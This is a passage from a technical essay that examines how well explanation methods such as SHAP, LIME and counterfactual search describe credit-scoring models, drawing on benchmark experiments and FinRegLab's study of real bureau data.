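This matters for discrimination audits too. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may put weight on a protected characteristic to remove its influence from other inputs. An auditor needs to know how the inputs relate to each other and to the outcome before deciding what the weight means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between applications.

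### Inputs that are irrelevant to a decision

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical test of relevance. The test finds sets of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which no input can be dropped without losing that guarantee. An input that appears in none of these sets is irrelevant to that decision.

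*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a short example in which Shapley values get this backwards. The model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0.

For the record (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if we know only x₁, and to 1.25 if we know only x₂. The Shapley values are

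- x₁: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0
- x₂: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The inputs are independent, so correlation does not cause this failure. The zero arises because x₁ = 1 raises the output in one order and lowers it in the other. A monotonic constraint would prevent this particular failure, because the output could then never fall as x₁ rises.

Even for a monotonic model, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input first. Suppose a lender denies anyone who has a bankruptcy, and anyone who has all three of a recent delinquency, high utilisation and a short credit history. An applicant has the last three but no bankruptcy. If the four fields are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, the three adverse fields get Shapley values of 15/64 each and the bankruptcy field gets −17/64. The bankruptcy field's value is the largest in magnitude, although the applicant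 would have been denied with or without a bankruptcy.

But the value isn't absurd, because having no bankruptcy did make a denial less likely. A lender would also name the right three inputs if it listed only those that counted against the applicant. The example is a problem mainly for people who rank inputs by the size of their Shapley values and ignore the sign.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62 percent of them, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one for at least one record. But only 166 of these functions are monotonic, meaning that they never switch from yes to no when an input changes from no to yes, so the percentage is weak evidence about monotonic scoring models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this misranking exist for any number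 of inputs, but it does not show that lenders use them.

More recent work corrects the method instead of rejecting it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws entirely to the choice of value function. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement based on sets of inputs that guarantee the decision. If v(S) is 1 when the inputs in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise, the three adverse fields get 1/3 each and bankruptcy gets 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes scores that are zero for irrelevant inputs and positive for all others.

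These corrections fix the ranking but don't show the applicant how the score would respond to a change. At (1.5, 1.5), balance and utilisation each get ½ under models A, C and D, although guaranteeing the denial requires both inputs in models A and D and either one is enough in model C.

### Are trained scoring models better behaved?

A lender could reply that these are worst cases, and that a network trained on a few dozen financial inputs is much smoother. This reply has some theoretical support. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that local explanations are uninformative if the model could be any polynomial, but informative if its gradients are smooth and bounded.

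Some methods fail even when the model is smooth. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when the model's steepness is limited. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) makes a similar claim about irrelevant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the reference population, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope 25 to 50 percent of the time.

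Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval. For each of 20 records, they varied one numerical input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They then tested whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output and whether the input had an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which they suggest is because the networks had learned fairly simple functions.

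So the lender's reply may be right about the networks, but their simplicity mostly helped methods that use only the model's behaviour near the applicant. The networks were not constrained to be monotonic. If they had been, the direction test would be trivial, but testing which inputs have a large effect would still be worthwhile.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model to find out. For example, you might ask whether changing ten inputs by up to 5 percent could move the output by more than 1 percent. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, testing about 20,000 random changes would detect more than 90 percent of models whose output can move that much, with no false positives.

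A monotonic model needs far fewer runs. Its score is highest when all ten inputs are at the risky end of their ranges and lowest when all are at the safe end, so three runs, on those two records and the original, are enough to answer the question. Lenders get this advantage only if they query the model directly.

They still have to decide which inputs should move together. A run that lowers only the applicant's utilisation distinguishes models A, C and D, which Shapley values could not do. A run that also lowers his balance by the same amount gets the same score from all three.

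## Controlled experiments on models built or trained for the test

Bilodeau and colleagues checked attributions against how trained networks responded to small changes. Other researchers first choose which inputs will determine the outcome, then generate or alter data to match and train a model on it. They count an explanation as correct if it identifies those inputs.

Nobody has such a key for a real credit file, because nobody knows exactly what makes people default. But the key only shows which inputs determine the outcome in the data. When inputs are correlated, the model can rely on different ones, so an explanation that describes the model correctly can disagree with the key.

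### When the network doesn't use the planted input

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, gives an example with four inputs. An experimenter makes the outcome depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A network could predict very well from C and D alone. If it did, the experimenter would mark an explanation that correctly named C and D as wrong.

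Suppose that everyone with an above-average balance defaults and nobody else does. Balance, the planted input, is jointly normal with utilisation, with correlation ρ. A network that reads only utilisation can do no better than predict default whenever utilisation is above average. It is right when both inputs fall on the same side of their averages, which happens with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. We therefore know that a network uses balance only if its accuracy is higher than this. A network that adds the two inputs makes half as many mistakes as one that reads only utilisation.

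| Correlation | Accuracy from utilisation alone | Accuracy from the sum of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 98% |

When balance and utilisation have a correlation of 0.9, a network needs more than 86 percent accuracy before we can be sure that it uses balance at all, and at 92 percent it might still give both inputs equal weight. Noise makes it harder to tell which input the network uses. If a quarter of the outcomes are flipped at random, a network that uses balance perfectly gets 75 percent right, and one that uses only utilisation gets 68 percent.

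Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by generating independent inputs. Their generator creates several well-separated clusters of records. For each cluster, it randomly picks which inputs matter and how much, and computes the outcome from a weighted sum of those inputs. These choices form the answer key, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on this data will follow it. The benchmark's synthetic dataset has 5,000 records with 20 inputs, and its software measures how well an explanation's top inputs agree with the key, including their order and sign.

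The guarantee is useful, but it depends on removing the correlation that causes most of the trouble in credit scoring. A method could get full marks on this dataset and still divide a score badly between balance and utilisation. (The inputs are not quite independent over the whole dataset either. If the clusters have different averages, one input's value can reveal which cluster a record belongs to, and so hint at the others. Marginal replacement would then mix values from different clusters and create records that lie between them.)

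Benchmarks still commonly use answer keys that are not guaranteed to match what the model relies on. *OpenXAI* criticizes an earlier benchmark, XAI-Bench, for this, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) lists keys defined independently of the model as a main weakness of tests that plant a known answer in tabular data. It notes that some image benchmarks avoid this problem by changing parts of a picture and recording how the model's prediction changes, so that the key comes from the model itself. A lender could do the same with credit inputs, but would have to decide which inputs to change together.

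### Making the other inputs useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found another way to make a network use the planted input. They weaken everything else it could use:

1. Take photographs of two bird species. Keep each correct label with probability r, and otherwise swap it for the other species.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph that now has one of the two labels.
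3. Train a network on the result. A network that ignores the artefact can't be expected to get more than a fraction r of the labels right (for r of at least 0.5), so one that does clearly better must be using it.

At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the bird itself doesn't help predict them. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must then rely almost entirely on the artefact, and a good explanation should give nearly all the credit to the part of the picture the artefact affects.

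They trained 100 networks this way, using blurring, pixel noise, watermarks and changes in brightness or hue. Seventy percent of the networks were more than 95 percent accurate. Of the five attribution methods tested, SHAP did best. On average, it put 69 percent of its total attribution on the affected region, which covered 40 percent of the picture. Random attribution would have put 40 percent there, and correct attribution close to 100 percent.

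The methods often detected a watermark when it was present but failed to detect when it was missing, even though a network can use a missing watermark as evidence for the other label. A similar problem could arise with credit records, where an empty delinquency field is also evidence, but these tests used only images and text.

Earlier benchmarks of this kind were easier to misread. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and concluded that some methods were more likely than others to credit inputs that don't matter. Zhou and colleagues dispute its assumption that attributions for a network that classifies backgrounds should credit a foreground object correlated with the label, because the network could get every answer right from the background alone. They also trained a model on another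 group's dataset of dogs and birds, in which the model was meant to rely on the background, and found that it could reach high accuracy from the foreground alone, the background alone or both.

In the experiment most relevant to correlated inputs, Zhou and colleagues raised r from 0.5 to 1, which made the bird and the artefact increasingly carry the same information. They used Shapley values to divide credit for the network's accuracy between the two and work out what share the artefact should get. For a perfect network, the accuracy is 0.5 with neither source of information, 1 with the artefact alone or with both, and at most r with the bird alone. The artefact's share is then at least 1.5 − r.

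The artefact should receive all the attribution at r = 0.5, at least 80 percent at r = 0.7 and at least half at r = 1. All 120 trained networks were more than 95 percent accurate. With watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the artefact fell clearly as r rose, while plain gradients stayed within the predicted range only for pictures that had the watermark. With the other artefacts, neither method followed the pattern.

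But this test also gets weaker as the overlap grows. It is strictest at r = 0.5, where the artefact is independent of everything else in the picture. At r = 1, giving the artefact anywhere from half to all of the credit is acceptable, because the network might use the bird as well or ignore it. The test can't show, for example, which of two duplicate delinquency indicators a network uses.

Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks labeled over 97 percent of the reviews correctly, so they must have been using these words. Yet their attention weights, which some people read as attributions, gave the articles only 8.6 percent of the total, close to the articles' 7.9 percent share of the words.

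In another version, the articles matched the label in the first half of each review and were uninformative in the second half. Over eleven training runs, the informative articles got an average of 15.9 percent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. All the networks were over 97 percent accurate, so retraining changed the explanation far more than the accuracy.

They recommend that developers, before explaining the real model, train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their explanation method finds it. A lender could do this easily by randomising which loans in its own data are labelled as defaults and adding an artificial field that matches the new labels. A method that missed the field would be a poor choice for explaining denials. Finding it would be an easier test than explaining the real model, because the artificial field wouldn't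 be correlated with anything in the credit file.

### An answer key based on the outcome

The suppressor experiments define importance differently. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming and colleagues counted an input as important only if it was statistically associated with the outcome. They generated artificial 64-pixel images by adding three patterns: a signal that depended on the label, a distractor that did not, and noise. Some pixels contained the distractor but no signal, which made them suppressors.

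One study tested SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and other methods, including several designed for neural networks, on two versions of a trained linear classifier, a logistic regression and a single-layer neural network. Most of the methods did not distinguish the important pixels from the suppressors.

By this answer key, any importance SHAP assigns to a suppressor is an error, even though the model's output does depend on the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues defend the key with a medical example. A model puts weight on sex only to correct for the different normal levels of a blood marker in men and women, and a doctor who sees that weight could mistake sex for a risk factor.

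*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* analyses a two-input version of these experiments and shows that the model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative input. Two methods, M-Plots and FIRM, nevertheless assign the suppressor an importance of exactly zero. Both use the average score of people who share a value of the input, so, like Pattern, they would credit utilisation under model B.

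The choice of data limits these results as much as the choice of key. Each experimenter plants one kind of overlap, such as a shared distractor or a watermark that matches the label. A credit file combines several kinds, whose strengths differ between groups of borrowers. A planted test can prove that a method fails in a given situation, but it doesn't measure how often that situation occurs in a lender's files or show how a network trained on those files has divided its weights among overlapping inputs.

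### Do the top-ranked inputs change the decision?

Researchers can also check attributions without planting anything, by searching for counterfactuals in which only certain inputs may change. Here, an input is necessary if changing it alone can reverse the decision, and sufficient if no change to the other inputs alone can reverse it.

The applicant at (1.5, 1.5) has the same Shapley values under models A (the sum of the inputs), C (twice the larger) and D (twice the smaller), but model C differs from the other two on both properties.

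| Model and input | Can changing it alone reverse the denial? | Does keeping it fixed guarantee the denial? |
|---|---|---|
| A: either input | Yes | No |
| B: balance | Yes | Yes |
| B: utilisation | No | No |
| C: either input | No | Yes |
| D: either input | Yes | No |

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this kind on census income, LendingClub loan and German credit data. The inputs that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's decision.

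This is weaker evidence against the attributions than it may seem, because their ranking could still be correct. In a model that adds up many small contributions, the largest one may be too small to reverse a decision by itself, and the others may be able to reverse it without the largest.

### Validity, plausibility and faithfulness

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, argue that a good counterfactual has to do more than change the decision. They call a counterfactual **valid** if the model gives it the desired decision, **plausible** if it looks like a real record with that outcome, and **faithful** if it looks like the records that the model has learned to associate with that outcome.

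In one experiment, three search methods each altered a picture of a handwritten nine until a digit-reading network confidently classified it as a seven, so all three results were valid counterfactuals. One looked almost identical to the original nine, another looked distorted, and the third looked much more like a real seven. The third came from a method that uses a second network to keep its pictures realistic, so it may reflect the second network more than the one it is meant to explain.

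Measuring faithfulness requires some way to find out what the model associates with a decision. Altmeyer and colleagues treat the network's raw output for that decision as a measure of how typical a record is. They call the negative of this output the energy, so low energy means a strong association. They then generate samples:

1. Start from a random record.
2. Move it a small step in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, and add a little random noise.
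3. Repeat this 500 times and keep the final record.

The experiments on the credit datasets use ten generated samples for each counterfactual. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real training records with the desired outcome.

Their search method, ECCCo, keeps Wachter and colleagues' penalties for a wrong decision and for distance from the original record, and adds penalties for high energy and for uncertainty. For the uncertainty penalty, they use held-out records to work out how strong the network's output must be before they can rule out a label at a chosen error rate. They penalize a counterfactual if they can't rule out a denial. The search continues until the total penalty stops falling, so it usually goes well past the cutoff.

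### Results on credit data

One of the test datasets, Give Me Some Credit, comes from a public competition to predict financial distress. Altmeyer and colleagues balanced the two outcomes, which left 13,370 records, and trained networks that were 73 to 75 percent accurate. Some were ordinary networks, and others were joint energy models, which also learn to generate realistic records. The table compares ECCCo with the basic search of Wachter and colleagues and with REVISE, which uses a second network to keep its counterfactuals realistic. Lower values are better in every column except the last.

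| Network and search | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Size of change | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, basic search | 3.85 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 97% |
| Ordinary network, ECCCo | 3.84 | 1.69 | 3.25 | 98% |
| Ordinary network, REVISE | 3.78 | 0.63 | 4.52 | 69% |
| Five joint energy models, basic search | 1.40 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 98% |
| Five joint energy models, ECCCo | 1.29 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 99% |
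| Five joint energy models, REVISE | 1.05 | 0.74 | 4.40 | 60% |

On the ordinary network, ECCCo almost tripled the size of the change and made the record less realistic, with practically no gain in faithfulness. With an ensemble of five ordinary networks, it reduced unfaithfulness from 4.11 to 3.86 but more than doubled implausibility. With the joint energy models, it improved both measures. REVISE scored better still on both, but its averages include the approximately 40 percent of its counterfactuals that did not change the decision.

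Altmeyer and colleagues report that versions of ECCCo gave the most faithful counterfactuals across the models and datasets they highlight, often by a wide margin. Their results on German credit data were more modest, but the networks trained on it were only 51 to 58 percent accurate, so it hardly matters what those networks had learned.

An earlier version of ECCCo directly penalised distance from the generated samples. It cut unfaithfulness to 1.21 on the ordinary network, but it was optimising nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The researchers dropped this version because it was slow and generally produced less plausible counterfactuals.

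The basic search and ECCCo each left only 14 percent of the inputs unchanged on the ordinary network. A lender would have to decide which changes to leave out to get a short list of reasons from a counterfactual that changes almost every field.

The energy measure has a further problem with the kind of model a lender might use. A network trained only to separate good payers from bad ones need not learn what a typical good payer looks like. In model A, the energy for approval keeps falling as balance and utilisation fall, so nothing stops the samples from drifting towards impossible values. In a monotonic network, the record with every input at the safe end of its range has the lowest energy for approval, even if no borrower looks like that. Altmeyer and colleagues mention that their search sometimes overshoots unless they restrain the energy.

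For this reason, a claim can be true without being faithful in their sense. If a lender tells someone that he would have been approved with a lower balance, the claim is true as long as the model approves the changed record, however far that record is from the generated samples. The distance matters only if the lender also claims that the record is typical of the people its model approves.

Their warning about plausibility does apply to credit. A realistic counterfactual can make a bad model look sensible, because the realism may come from the search method. Altmeyer (2026) argues in his dissertation, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, that focusing on plausibility can lead people to trust untrustworthy systems. He proposes using faithful counterfactuals during training so that the model itself learns plausible ones. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in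 *GradCFA*, still evaluate their counterfactuals on validity, closeness, sparsity, plausibility and diversity, with no separate test of faithfulness.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

A valid counterfactual can fail after the lender retrains its network. Black, Wang and Fredrikson (2022), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in a single training record. Counterfactuals from one network often failed on another. Making the change larger did not reliably prevent this, and how sharply the network's output varied around the counterfactual mattered more.

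Correlated inputs make such failures easy to produce, even without curvature. Suppose a lender's network behaves like model B this year and, after retraining, like model A, which makes nearly the same decisions. Suppose also that everyone model B denies lowers their balance to 1, exactly as their nearest counterfactual specifies. Under model A, the 73 percent of them with a utilisation above 1 still score more than 2.

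The table shows how many would still be denied if they went further, or if their utilisation fell by 0.9 for each unit their balance fell, as it might in real life.

| What changes | Stop at model B's cutoff of 2 | Continue to a score of 1.5 under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Balance alone | 73% denied by model A | 56% |
| Balance, with utilisation following | 41% | 9% |

Going further helps much more when both inputs change. If only the balance falls, the new record combines a moderate balance with high utilisation, and models A and B disagree most about such unusual records. Altmeyer and colleagues cite work by Artelt and others that found that plausible counterfactuals are typically more robust too.

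A lender could also promise to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period, regardless of its new model's output. This would protect the applicant, but the explanation would still describe the old model.

Applicants who act on the advice can change the next model. If many of them lower their balances to just below the cutoff, the lender will retrain on data that includes their new balances and whether they repaid. Altmeyer's dissertation simulates such effects and concludes that finding the easiest change for each individual ignores hidden harms that recourse causes to others.

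## Tests on real credit files

With real credit files, there is no known correct explanation to compare against, so researchers alter a record, run the model again and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies. They have proposed many measures based on such checks, and these can rank the same two explanations differently. When FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, tested explanation tools on credit bureau data, the tools that did worse on one test of the simplest model did better on the other.

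### Three scores that can disagree

Let s(x) be the model's score for a denied applicant, with higher scores meaning higher risk, and let R be the set of inputs that an explanation names as reasons. Three common measures of faithfulness are:

- **Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(R kept, everything else replaced). A small difference is good, because it means that the named inputs are enough to produce the score.
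- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(R replaced, everything else kept). A large difference is good, because it means that the score depends on the named inputs.
- **Infidelity** = the average of (Σⱼ φⱼIⱼ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². This one is for attributions. Iⱼ is the amount by which the tester lowers input j, and φⱼ is the attribution per unit of that input. The sum is the fall in the score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. A small average is good.

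Overlapping inputs can easily make these measures disagree. Suppose a model adds 3 points if either or both of balance and utilisation are high, and 2 points for a recent delinquency. An applicant with all three problems scores 5. The tester replaces an input by changing it from "yes" to "no". One explanation identifies the applicant's balance, and another identifies his delinquency.

| Measure | Explanation naming balance | Explanation naming delinquency | Which is better? |
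|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Balance |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Delinquency |

A high balance is enough to add 3 points by itself, but lowering it achieves nothing while utilisation is still high.

Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which inputs the tester changes together. Shapley values for this applicant are 1.5 for balance, 1.5 for utilisation and 2 for delinquency, while removing one input at a time gives 0, 0 and 2. If the tester changes one input at a time, the removal values predict every fall exactly and have an infidelity of 0, against 1.5 for the Shapley values. If the tester changes balance and utilisation together, and delinquency separately, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the removal values have 4.5. The second test is more realistic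 for inputs that tend to move together, but the formula works with either.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four inputs in which each of the three measures gives its best score to a different explanation. The explanation with the best infidelity score ranks inputs 1 and 2 highest, the one with the best sufficiency score ranks 2 and 3 highest, and the one with the best comprehensiveness score ranks 3 and 4 highest. The model's score never falls when an input changes from 0 to 1, so constraining the model to be monotonic would not prevent the disagreement.

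In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), all at Capital One, compared measures of how faithful explanations are to a model, using tabular data, the form that credit files take. They found that the measures did not agree, which leaves users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that finding the most accurate measure can't settle the disagreement, because each measure tests a different claim. They rewrite eight published measures in a common three-part form: which altered records the tester tries, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results. The measures are defined to calculate different things, so calculating them more precisely would not make them agree.

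This is convincing for the example above, where it is true that his balance is enough to add 3 points but false that lowering his balance alone would help. Readers who know which of these claims an explanation makes know which measure to use, but they can't work that out from a list of inputs alone.

### How FinRegLab tested the tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports a study by FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures supported the project. Seven companies that sell explanation software took part, but the report does not match results to companies.

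The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered 2009 to 2017. The researchers selected people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012 and split just over 600,000 records evenly between training and testing. The models predicted whether someone who got a card would have a severe delinquency or charge-off on any card, or a bankruptcy, within 24 months.

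The team built four models of its own. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network (two hidden layers of 8 units) | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Large neural network (two hidden layers of 30 units) | 652 | 0.860 |

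The 652 inputs overlapped heavily. Many were flags that marked another input as missing or unusually large. One company removed 152 duplicates before building its own model. The team's two larger models used all 652 inputs, so they had the problem of duplicate delinquency indicators on a large scale.

The researchers then drew 3,000 applicants whose risk of default was above 10 percent according to XGBoost, and treated them as denied. For each applicant and model, the tools were used to identify four inputs that drove the denial. Five companies supplied answers, and the researchers added four sets from free software, for a total of nine.

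Six of the nine used SHAP, and the other three used LIME. Of the six that used SHAP, four named the inputs with the largest positive values, which raised the predicted risk the most. The other two named the inputs with the largest values in either direction.

### Two tests without an answer key

For the nearest-neighbour test, the researchers took a denied applicant, found the other applicant most similar on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model denied that person too. If it often approved these neighbours, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. For comparison, they repeated the search using four inputs chosen at random.

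This test is close to sufficiency, except that the other inputs take the values of a real person. That avoids impossible records, but the test can make an input look important even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose an explanation of model B, which uses only balance, names only utilisation. About 79 percent of the people who share the applicant's utilisation of 1.5 would also be denied, because most of them have high balances. Only 16 percent of all applicants would be denied, so utilisation would look like a good explanation.

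The perturbation test is closer to comprehensiveness. The researchers moved the four named inputs in the favourable direction where they could, kept everything else fixed, and recorded the change in the predicted risk of default. They did the same with four random inputs and with the four inputs most correlated with the named ones.

The last comparison is the most relevant to correlated inputs. In model B, changing utilisation would not affect the score but changing balance would lower it, so an explanation that named utilisation would have picked the input with less effect. In model A, which adds the two inputs, changing either would have the same effect.

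The table gives average results for SHAP answers ranked by positive value, for LIME, and for random inputs. The rows for the larger models combine XGBoost with the large neural network, so they do not show the network's results separately.

| Models and method | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted risk | Denials reversed | Beat correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models, SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 13% | 100% |
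| Larger models, LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% | 56% |
| Larger models, random | 33% | 0 | 2% | |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 9% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% | 100% |
| Logistic regression, random | 27% | +1 point | 2% | |

On the larger models, the SHAP answers in the table clearly did better than the others on both tests. All four beat the correlated inputs, so on average these tools could pick out inputs that affected the model's output more than their closest correlates did. LIME beat random inputs in only 56 percent of cases on the perturbation test, and its recommended changes slightly raised the predicted risk on average.

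When the tools ignored the sign in ranking SHAP values, the share of approved neighbours rose from between 3 and 6 percent to between 15 and 24 percent. A large negative value belongs to an input that helped the applicant, as the absence of a bankruptcy did in the earlier example, so that input can't be a reason for the denial. Some of the LIME answers also ignored the sign, which may account for part of their poor results. But even the best LIME answer had 20 percent of neighbours approved, compared with at most 6 percent for the four SHAP answers that kept the sign.

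On logistic regression, SHAP did better at finding neighbours who were also denied, but changing the inputs LIME identified reduced the predicted risk more. One of the SHAP answers that ignored the sign raised the predicted risk by 8 points. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME did well because its linear approximation suits this model.

Even where the tools succeeded on the larger models, the effects were small. A change of 4 points is small compared with the spread of predicted risk among the 3,000 applicants, and changing the four inputs named by the best tool reversed only 15 percent of the denials. Blattner and colleagues point out that the models have hundreds of inputs, that some applicants were far above the cutoff, and that they kept all changes within the range of the data. They also conclude that the named inputs have their full effect only when correlated inputs change with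 them. That is plausible, but they infer it mainly from the better results of the neighbour test, which measures something else. Changing whole groups of inputs, as in the group removals described earlier, would have tested this conclusion directly.

Four companies also supplied their own models, and the perturbation results for these were more mixed. For the four models where the named inputs could be compared with correlated ones, the named inputs did better between 62 and 100 percent of the time.

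The researchers did not know which inputs the model relied on, so they could only compare the tools with each other and with simple alternatives. Even if the input a tool picks does better than the inputs most correlated with it, the tool may have missed a more important input elsewhere in the file. Most of the reported results are averages, which could hide wrong reasons for many applicants.

### Agreement after grouping

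When inputs overlap, two good tools can easily name different ones. One could name the number of accounts 30 days late and the other the number 60 days late, though both indicate missed payments. Blattner and colleagues therefore counted how many of the four inputs named by each tool matched between each pair of tools, first as individual inputs and then as broader groups.

| Level of comparison | SHAP, larger models | LIME, larger models | SHAP, logistic regression |
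|---|---|---|---|
| Individual inputs | 1.79 of 4 | 0.31 | 2.38 |
| 56 groups (kind of information and loan product) | 2.13 | 1.31 | 2.60 |
| 14 groups (kind of information) | 2.25 | 1.51 | 2.71 |
| 4 groups (loan product) | 3.10 | 2.41 | 3.17 |

(The SHAP columns again include only answers that kept the sign.)

The report's introduction says grouping and correlation resolve most of the disagreement among the good tools on the larger models. The table supports this only for the four broadest groups. Before grouping, a typical pair of tools disagreed on 2.21 of its four inputs. The 14 groups resolve about a fifth of that disagreement, and the 56 groups less.

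The four broadest groups are mortgages, home equity lines, credit cards and inputs that don't concern a specific product. Using these groups resolves 59 percent of the disagreements, but a missed card payment and high card utilisation then count as the same reason. With only four groups, any two lists of reasons would often agree. LIME gains even more from the grouping than SHAP does, although its explanations were often no better than random.

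Blattner and colleagues also measured how strongly the tools' answers were correlated, comparing each input on one list with the input in the same position on the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average correlation was 45 for SHAP on the larger models, 13 for LIME and 17 for random pairs of inputs. So the good tools' answers were related. But a pair counts as 100 when the same input is in the same position on both lists, so the average for pairs of different inputs must be lower than 45.

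Some of the disagreement therefore arises only because the tools select different inputs from among those that overlap, but some of it is real. If a lender switched from one good tool to another, an applicant could receive noticeably different reasons, even if the lender described those reasons in fairly broad terms.

The bureau required the researchers to hide the names of certain inputs, so the companies could not word their answers as they would in a real notice. The study therefore can't show how much disagreement would remain in the notices applicants receive.

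Changing the model altered the explanations more than changing the explanation tool did. When the same SHAP method explained XGBoost and the large neural network, only 30 percent of the named inputs matched (1.2 out of four), although the two models were almost equally accurate. The small neural network and logistic regression used the same 44 inputs, but only 7 percent of the reasons matched.

The low overlap is not evidence against SHAP, because a faithful method has to explain models A and B differently: they make nearly the same decisions but use utilisation differently. The low overlap suggests that such differences are common among models trained on real credit files, although it may be partly due to applicants whom the two models scored differently.

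### Finding a way to be approved

FinRegLab also asked the companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within 12 months. The companies knew which inputs could change in that time, in which direction, and how much they usually changed. Two used algorithms that search for counterfactuals, and others started from SHAP values or groups of similar approved applicants.

| Model | Changes per applicant | Denials reversed | Changes larger than any in the data |
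|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful method for the large neural network reversed 73 percent of the denials but changed an average of 538 inputs per applicant. The least successful reversed 16 percent and changed an average of four. When a model relies on hundreds of overlapping inputs, changing only a few of them may not be enough to reverse the decision for an applicant far from the cutoff.

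The suggested changes also overlapped little with the reasons for denial. For the large neural network, a company's list of suggested changes and its list of reasons typically had one input in common, and for 36 percent of applicants they had none. Two companies' suggestions for the same applicant had nothing in common 82 percent of the time. Suggestions can differ without being wrong, since model A alone has three equally short counterfactuals for one applicant. Blattner and colleagues did not check whether the differing inputs were correlated, so they may have overstated the disagreement.

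More seriously, the companies received no information about which inputs tend to change together. If someone's highest utilisation over the past year falls, the average probably falls too, so a method that changes only the highest utilisation underestimates the benefit. Such a method can also overestimate the benefit. For example, if an applicant pays off his cards with a personal loan, the higher loan balance cancels part of the improvement.

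### What a monotonic network settles

Equifax, which sells monotonic networks, argues that the model matters more than the method of explaining it. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, by Equifax staff, compares the company's NeuroDecision network with an unconstrained one. The staff built both networks from a sample of 200,000 people, using the same 56 inputs to predict serious delinquency on subprime car loans.

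The reasons came from a standard method called points below maximum, applied to a scoring system in which higher scores are better. The method sets each input in turn to its best possible value, calculates how many points the applicant would gain, and lists the inputs with the largest gains.

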